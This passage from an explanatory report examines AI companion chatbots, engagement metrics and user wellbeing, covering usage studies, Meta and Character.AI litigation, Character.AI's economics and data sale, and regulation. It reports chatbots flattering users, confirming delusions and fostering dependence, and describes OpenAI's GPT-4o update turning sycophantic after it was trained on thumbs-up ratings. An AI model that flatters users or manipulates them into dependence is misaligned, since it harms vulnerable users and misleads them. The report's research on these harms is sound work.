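| The person described a friend, partner or similar | 51.0% of people | −0.32 |
| The donated sessions included companionship | 92.9% of donors had at least one such session | −0.27 for each SD increase in the share of sessions |

The differences appear to be in points on the wellbeing questionnaire. The largest is about the same as the 0.47-point gap between single people and people in relationships in the same model.

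The result is in the same direction on all three measures, so it is less likely to depend on one badly worded question. But these models compare people who used chatbots with equal intensity, and more intense users generally reported higher wellbeing. In a model that adjusted for the size of people's social networks instead, the difference for those who chose companionship as their main reason was only 0.22 points.

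The "intensity" scale also measured more than time spent, combining daily use and the number of characters a person talked to with five questions about emotional connection and daily routine. Stanford (2026) reports that pride in using the technology was among the things associated with higher wellbeing. Cheerful people may simply give more positive answers to such questions.

The paper reports that the link between companionship and lower wellbeing was stronger among intense users. This was because more intense use went with higher wellbeing among people who used chatbots mainly for other reasons, by 0.30 points per standard deviation of intensity. Among those who mainly wanted companionship, intensity made almost no difference.

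The pattern is different for self-disclosure, or willingness to share personal thoughts and feelings with a chatbot. This table compares each group with a person who discloses an average amount and uses chatbots mainly for something else, based on the paper's coefficients. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average.

| Main reason for use | Low disclosure | Average disclosure | High disclosure |
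|---|---|---|---|
| Something else | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Companionship | +0.02 | −0.28 | −0.58 |

Companionship users who disclosed little were doing about as well as anyone else, while those who disclosed a lot were doing much worse. In human relationships, disclosure usually goes with better wellbeing. Chatbots may lack whatever makes confiding in a friend helpful, but what people disclosed suggests another explanation, that people in a crisis have more to disclose. Emotional distress was a theme in 60.8% of the highly disclosing conversations and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%.

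These patterns are also based on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason. Neither the disclosure result nor the intensity result was statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues instead identified companionship from people's descriptions.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. A network one standard deviation smaller was associated with an increase of about three percentage points in the chance of naming companionship as the main reason for using them. The association with wellbeing was much stronger. People with the smaller network scored about half a point lower, and chatbot companionship did not detectably narrow that gap.

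The published coefficients suggest that, among people with small networks, more intense chatbot users reported higher wellbeing than less intense ones, and by a wider margin than among people with many friends. This contradicts Stanford's article, which also says that intense use among people with small networks went with poor wellbeing. People with small networks did have lower wellbeing, but this was associated with having few friends, or with seeking companionship, rather than with heavy use in general.

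### A small group with most of the emotional use

Surveys miss people who do not answer them, and users can misjudge their own behaviour. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's records instead. The team, from OpenAI and MIT, analysed more than three million conversations without any person reading them.

The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or "sweetie". Five check for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If one of these finds a match, the related classifiers among the other 20 check for details, such as the user seeking support or expressing affection.

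The study focused on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to it aloud. The researchers classed anyone who ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on any one day as a "power user" and then followed them. Even among these users, emotional use was concentrated in a minority. For most classifiers, most of the roughly 6,000 power users analysed in detail had few or no matching conversations, often fewer than 1%. The top tenth had matches regularly, and a few people had them in more than half of their conversations.

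An average can improve while things get worse for part of that minority. Suppose 900 of a chatbot's users show signs of dependence in 1% of their conversations and 100 show them in 40%, for an average of 4.9%. A new version halves the rate among the 900 but doubles it, to 80%, for ten of the 100. The average falls to 4.85%, so a company that watched only this figure would see a slight improvement.

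The classifiers detect what people and chatbots say, not whether anyone is worse off. A user who triggers one by seeking support may get that support. Longer conversations also have more chances to trigger a classifier. But the results matched what users said about themselves. Among about 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often.

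Phang and colleagues also looked for escalation over the three months of the study. Among power users with at least 14 days of use, emotional cues mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased for a small group. The records cannot show whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in the users' lives caused those increases.

Most people who use dedicated companions do not appear to use them heavily either. In a survey described in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, 15% of companion users logged on every day and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. These are self-reports, and people with the strongest habits may be the most reluctant to describe them.

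### Harmful conversations that users liked

Concentration also matters in the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could undermine someone's judgement: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to take actions that do not fit their values. Another Claude model rated each from "none" to "severe". For example, validating a questionable belief counted as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe.

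| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3% |

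At a hundred million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all use, so an overall rate is a poor guide to the conversations of someone who talks to Claude mainly about a failing marriage.

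The classifier analysed only one conversation at a time, and people seldom return to report that they took bad advice, so the measured rates of actual harm are probably too low. Signs of such harm were most strongly associated with users who treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it, which suggests that the risk could be greater on apps built to encourage attachment.

The finding that users tended to approve of such conversations comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It held for all three kinds of distortion, and when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when the conversation showed that the user had judged or acted against their own values. Those conversations often contained expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me".

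Developers can learn about harm from a rating only if the user notices the harm before rating the conversation. Someone who has just become convinced that colleagues are spying on them is likely to feel grateful. Training on thumbs-up ratings would then reward the replies that convinced them, as it did with the simulated users who wanted permission to drink. However, the ratings cover whole conversations and do not show how the same person would have rated a more sceptical reply.

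The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into undermining the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the highest-scoring ones. This barely changed the share of harmful replies. Training the reward model on more than user approval seems to have removed most of the bias found in raw approval without pushing replies in the opposite direction. A companion developer that trained directly on thumbs-up ratings or continued chatting could not assume that this bias would be removed.

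### Attachment, addiction or neither

Heavy users' experience of a chatbot over time depends partly on the views they bring to it. Hwang, Li and colleagues, in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then asked 110 of them to talk to a plain chatbot, "Study Bot", once a week for four weeks. How people saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot. The two views differed at first but began to converge in the third week.

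This suggests that people can transfer a way of relating from one chatbot to another, even without a carefully designed character. It does not show whether they were inclined to bond with chatbots from the start or learned to by using their companions. Study Bot also used earlier conversations as context, so it became more familiar over time.

Researchers disagree about whether to call the strongest of these bonds an addiction. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study led by doctoral student Karen Shen, which concluded that some people show addictive patterns of use and that chatbot design could be partly to blame. According to Neuroscience News, the team compared 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted, or feared they were, with six components of behavioural addiction. These are usually listed as preoccupation, use to change mood, needing increasing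 amounts, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse.

The posts described role-play, emotional attachment and endless questions and answers. Some writers could not stop thinking about a chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or had problems at work or in relationships. The posts are good evidence that some people have serious difficulties, but they can't show how many do, because the researchers looked for people already worried about addiction.

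*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a more cautious conclusion from a review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The review found that people form personally meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but that the studies did not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. It instead describes a wide spectrum of involvement.

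Part of the dispute is about measurement. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes one definition of generative AI addiction as excessive attachment to AI systems and difficulty stopping. People who report on a questionnaire that they feel distressed without their chatbot could be experiencing withdrawal, but they could also miss it as they would miss a friend who moved away, or they may rely on it for tasks such as writing every email.

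The distinction affects what a company should do. Time limits could help someone who keeps chatting against their own wishes, but abruptly cutting off someone who relies on a companion for comfort could hurt them. The definition in the *Digital Addiction* experiment is easier to test than one based on a questionnaire about distress, because it depends on whether use forms a habit and exceeds what people would choose in advance. Under this definition, a strong bond that the user has good reason to keep need not count as addiction.

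### Do lonely people seek companions, or do companions make people lonely?

Selection alone could produce a gap as large as the one on Character.AI. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users are lonely and score 1.5 points lower on wellbeing than the rest. If 70 of the lonely users and 50 of the others seek companionship, lonely people make up 58% of the companionship group and 26% of everyone else. The companionship group then scores 0.48 points lower on average, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

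Following people over time lets researchers check which change came first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial in which students texted a stranger or a chatbot, did this in a study covered by PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. They found signs that loneliness and chatbot use influence each other. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, and The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reported that people tended to feel more isolated after they increased their use.

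Even this order of events does not prove that chatbots caused the loneliness, because something like a slow breakup could lead to both chatbot use and loneliness. Folk and Dunn called their evidence initial, and PsyPost noted that it was observational and relied on self-reports.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users who took up companions with similar users who had not. The changes in the companion users' later posts were mixed, and included more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching can account for what people had posted before, but not for events they never mentioned.

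Lonely people probably seek out AI companions, which then deepen their loneliness. The evidence for the first effect is stronger because it requires only that loneliness comes first, while the later increase in loneliness could still be due to other events in people's lives. The effect may also vary, and Scientific American describes an emerging view that a companion can help or harm depending on the person, how they use it and how it behaves.

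The design of companions matters just as much if lonely people are more likely to use them, because any harm will then fall disproportionately on people who already have less support. These users may also shape what the chatbot learns, because heavy users contribute more messages to a training set unless the developer limits how much each person can add.

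## Company documents, court cases and rules on design

Internal documents and sworn testimony can sometimes show why a company built its product as it did, which surveys and usage logs can't. They are weaker evidence of harm, because whistleblowers and opposing lawyers pick the documents that help their side, and a jury may have to decide only whether a product harmed one person.

### Facebook's points for comments

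In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions", mostly exchanges between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more value from it. Documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave the Wall Street Journal in 2021 revealed the scoring formula behind the change. A like earned a post 1 point, a share or an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people involved were.

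The goal was closer to wellbeing than watch time is, but the formula, like X's, did not distinguish friendly exchanges from arguments. Facebook's researchers warned of "unhealthy side effects" on news and politics, and European political parties told the company that they had begun posting more attacks because attacks now spread further. Staff proposed to stop boosting posts for being likely to set off long chains of comments and shares. Facebook did this for political and health topics in 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it would materially reduce the formula's measure of meaningful social interactions.

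Facebook's data scientists also found that posts that drew many angry-face reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation. The Washington Post reported that when Facebook cut the weight of that reaction to zero in 2020, people saw less misinformation and disturbing material but were just as active. Facebook responded to the leaks by saying that political division long predates its ranking changes. That is true, but it doesn't address the narrower charge that managers kept most of a proxy despite evidence that it was bad.

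One slide in the same leak had a misleading headline. It stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta, Facebook's parent company, pointed out that the figure covered only girls who had already reported such issues. Although the headline was Meta's own, anyone who quoted it without that detail greatly overstated the result.

### The study Meta stopped

In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a project called Mercury, in which some people stopped using Facebook for a week. These participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison than before. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result, which became public in November 2025 through a court filing by American school districts.

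Staff had argued internally that the finding was sound, and one compared keeping it quiet to the conduct of tobacco companies. Meta said that the study was flawed because participants who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit. The objection is reasonable, but the much larger Facebook trial of 2020, which was less open to this bias, still found a small improvement. Mercury therefore adds little to the evidence on how Facebook affects mood, and is more useful as evidence that companies don't publish everything they find.

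### Two verdicts and a settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine. She said features such as autoplay and endless scrolling had made her compulsively attached to the apps and worsened her depression. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

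Her lawyers relied heavily on internal documents. In one, an employee joked that Instagram was a drug and that its staff were "basically pushers". In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg set a goal of raising the time people spent by 12%. The email is stronger evidence than the joke, which shows what one employee felt, because it sets a target. Zuckerberg testified that the company no longer manages by such targets.

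Meta argued that the woman's difficulties came from her home life and predated her use of Instagram. YouTube argued that it is a video service rather than social media. The jury had to find only that the apps had contributed substantially to her difficulties, not that they were the sole cause. The verdict concerns one person, so it doesn't conflict with experiments that found little effect on the average user.

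In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case was mainly about whether Meta had misled the public about the danger of child sexual exploitation on its services, so it has less to do with engagement.

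The largest case, a suit that 29 states filed against Meta in 2023, was settled during trial. The trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2026. A lawyer for the states told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about mental health harms in order to hook children, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even at the expense of users' mental wellbeing. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend its record on child safety when the two sides settled.

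Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to 47 states, according to Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press report, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The amount in court records is up to $16.8 billion, according to Clausen and Fernandez (2026) in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. Either amount is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely.

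The settlement also changes the product for children. Ortutay lists a hard cap on daily time, pauses during use, no push notifications during school hours on weekdays, stronger age checks, controls on harmful content, and limits on "like" counts. The hard cap limits use however well the feed predicts what a child will watch, which no change to the ranking formula can do. But nothing on the list requires Meta to stop ranking posts by predicted engagement within the permitted time. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the states were right about the harm.

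### Whether blaming design threatens speech

American law largely protects online services from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects editorial choices. The plaintiffs therefore blamed design features instead of posts. Critics of the verdicts, such as Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, argue that design can't be separated from content, because people wouldn't keep scrolling through videos that bored them. On this view, a company that fears lawsuits over compulsive use will remove whatever lawful material people find most absorbing, and small services that can't afford a trial will remove more than large ones.

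The objection has some force against a broad claim that a feed is too engaging, but less against claims about autoplay or night-time notifications, which a company can switch off without removing any post. Claims about the scoring formula fall in between. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's moderation of its feed as expression, but expressly left open the case of algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A feed ranked purely by predicted clicks may therefore have weaker First Amendment protection than one that also applies the company's own standards.

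Courts have decided little so far about liability for chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a suit against Character.AI to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The developer of an AI companion also cannot blame another user for what the companion wrote.

### How a thumbs-up misled OpenAI

OpenAI has given an unusually frank account of how user approval made a chatbot too agreeable. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

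OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said that memory of past conversations might sometimes make sycophancy worse.

The update scored well on prepared questions, and a small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Managers relied on the good results and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the metrics look good.

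According to a New York Times investigation in November 2025, the version OpenAI chose had also scored well on how likely users were to return each day. If so, the retention measure didn't reveal the sycophancy and may have contributed to OpenAI's choice of that version. The rollback shows that approval ratings can make a widely used chatbot sycophantic within a single update, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed.

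OpenAI now says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. In August 2025 it wrote that it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for, and announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In the same statement, it said it also tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. It repeated the promise about time in January 2026, when it announced plans for advertising. The promise is meaningful but does not cover retention, and the New York Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. People who return every day out of emotional dependence would help to meet that goal.

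### Character.AI and its young users

The best-known lawsuits over companions concern Character.AI. In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III sued the company after he died by suicide at 14. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes Setzer's breakdown as closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with one of the app's characters. Other families brought similar cases, and the company settled several of them in January 2026. That month, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed a complaint accusing the app of encouraging "suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation". Because of the settlements, no jury has tested the families' claims about what caused the deaths.

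In October 2025, before it settled, the company limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day and announced that it would ban them from open-ended chat entirely from 25 November, according to the investment research firm Sacra. The ban went further than anything in Meta's settlement, which lets children keep using Instagram with a time limit.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, a form of bankruptcy that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a sworn declaration, its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave more prominence to the costs of running the app. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that, by the company's account, the business would have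 been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

### Whether longer chats pay

A feed can show a stored video again at little cost, but a chatbot has to compute every reply. A companion company may therefore not earn more the longer people talk, though critics often assume it does. The bankruptcy papers make it possible to compare the cost of replies with the income.

Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, who averaged about 120 minutes a day on the app, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). In August 2026 it took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, but lost $8 million to $9 million. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, according to 404 Media, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Computing alone therefore averaged $7 million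 a month, more than the company earned in its best month. Per monthly user, it spent about 58 cents on computing and earned 44 cents.

Advertising did not cover the cost of chats either. The company earned about 36 cents from advertisements for every dollar it spent on computing. Some of that computing served subscribers, who see no pop-up or banner advertisements and so brought in little advertising revenue. But advertising would have covered the computing for free users only if subscribers had accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total, and they made up about 2% of users. That estimate assumes the monthly price of $9.99 that Sacra gives, at which $2.8 million would pay for about 280,000 subscriptions. These figures are rough, because some of the computing was used to train models rather than answer users.

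Character.AI behaved as if long chats were expensive. It limited the use of features that need a lot of computing, such as "Swipes", which generate alternative replies, according to *Character.AI optimizes ad monetization across 1+ hour of daily user engagement*, a case study by Liftoff, one of the company's advertising partners. It also stopped building its own models from scratch and moved to cheaper chips. By 2026, its monthly computing bill was about half the 2024 figure of $13.8 million a month.

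This doesn't mean that engagement was worthless to it, because the three ways of earning money reward different things.

| Source of income | What an extra hour of chat brings | What the company gains most from |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | More advertisements, less the cost of computing | Long sessions with cheap replies |
| Subscription | Only cost, unless it persuades the user to pay or to renew | Users who feel they can't do without the companion |
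| In-app sales | More occasions to sell something | Moments when the user badly wants to continue |

If the company got 100 free users to chat for twice as long, at its average figures it would spend $58 more on computing each month and earn $21 more from advertising, a loss of $37. If the longer chats persuaded four of them to subscribe, the company would come out slightly ahead, ignoring app-store fees and the cost of serving the new subscribers. A subscription can therefore reward the company for users' attachment even when chatting itself only adds to its costs, so the ideal product commercially would be a companion that sends short replies but becomes indispensable to its users.

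Character.AI's advertising revenue was catching up with its costs, rising from $0.5 million in July 2025 to five times that 13 months later. In January 2026 the company halved its cost per token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. If it had halved the cost again, a further 40% rise in advertising revenue would have covered the whole computing bill. Liftoff says the aim of placing advertisements inside long conversations is to let revenue "scale with engagement". The cost of replies therefore limits engagement optimisation less as computing gets cheaper.

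In-app sales are harder to judge. Character.AI introduced them in early 2026. Users could earn or buy a currency called Charms and spend it on an hour without advertisements. Subscriptions and advertising account for all of the company's August revenue, so in-app sales either earned very little or appear under another heading. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had to pay to make up with her AI boyfriend, which shows the risk more clearly.

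Other companies have done better with similar products. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Wrtn, a South Korean company, earns more than $8 million a month from under 500,000 users of its AI storytelling apps, or about $17 each. Chai earned about $40 million a year from more than 10 million users, according to Sacra. That is at most 33 cents per user a month, less than Character.AI earned, but Chai keeps its costs down by using smaller models. Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Character.AI had a great many users who talked a lot and paid almost nothing, so its failure doesn't show that companionship can't be profitable.

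The usage figures are hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that an earlier chief executive gave an average of 80 minutes a day, when the app had 20 million monthly users. The rise to 120 minutes may mean that people became more absorbed, or only that light users left. Rijo notes that the declaration does not specify whether the 120-minute figure dates from before or after the company excluded minors from open-ended chat.

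### Who gets the conversations

When Character.AI went bankrupt, the assets it could sell to pay creditors included years of intimate conversations. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed a proposed sale that covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the data also included risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged, so it could evidently identify some people as being at risk. The buyer Character.AI selected, Smirks and Pangs, was one day old at the time, and the agreement did not require it to keep existing privacy protections.

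The same firm won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and other rights. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the buyer would keep the app running and not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

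The sale will give a new owner both the companions that adult users are attached to and a record of what those users told them. The buyer could also use those logs for the kind of training that Chai and Meta have described, and it needs to make a loss-making app profitable.

### Rules on what a product may aim for

Several governments now regulate engagement directly. Some rules require a warning, some restrict a feature, and others restrict the purpose of the design.

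| Rule | Applies from | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | August 2023 for the first very large platforms | Assess and reduce serious risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, including risks from recommender systems |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Do not use manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
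| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help; tell users at the start, and every three hours of continuous use, that they are not talking to a person |
| California companion law (SB 243) | 1 January 2026 | Disclose that the companion is an AI where users could be misled; have a suicide-prevention protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break |
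| China's interim measures on human-like AI | 15 July 2026 | Do not make replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence a design goal; remind users after two hours of continuous use |

The American companion laws mostly require warnings, and their thresholds are high. The average Character.AI user spent two hours a day on the app, so a typical user would never see a reminder that appears after three hours of continuous use. Those who do see it already know that they are talking to software. An earlier version of California's bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that clause before the bill passed.

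The EU has gone furthest in regulating feeds. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features affect users' wellbeing and had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night. It suggested phasing out endless scrolling, introducing effective breaks and changing the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

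The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025, come closest to regulating the scoring formula. They advise platforms to give more weight to what children say they want to see than to what their behaviour suggests. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the act.

China's measures address companions most directly, since they restrict what a company may design one to do. They also require providers to let users leave when they ask to, which would rule out many of the replies to farewells that auditors found on American apps. But because the restriction refers to a "goal", it may not cover a company that rewards its chatbot for getting another message and so produces dependence without aiming at it, as OpenAI produced flattery by rewarding approval. The EU's duty to assess risks covers such cases better, because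 it depends on a design's foreseeable effects, not its makers' intentions. However, it applies only to very large platforms and search engines, and most companion apps are neither.
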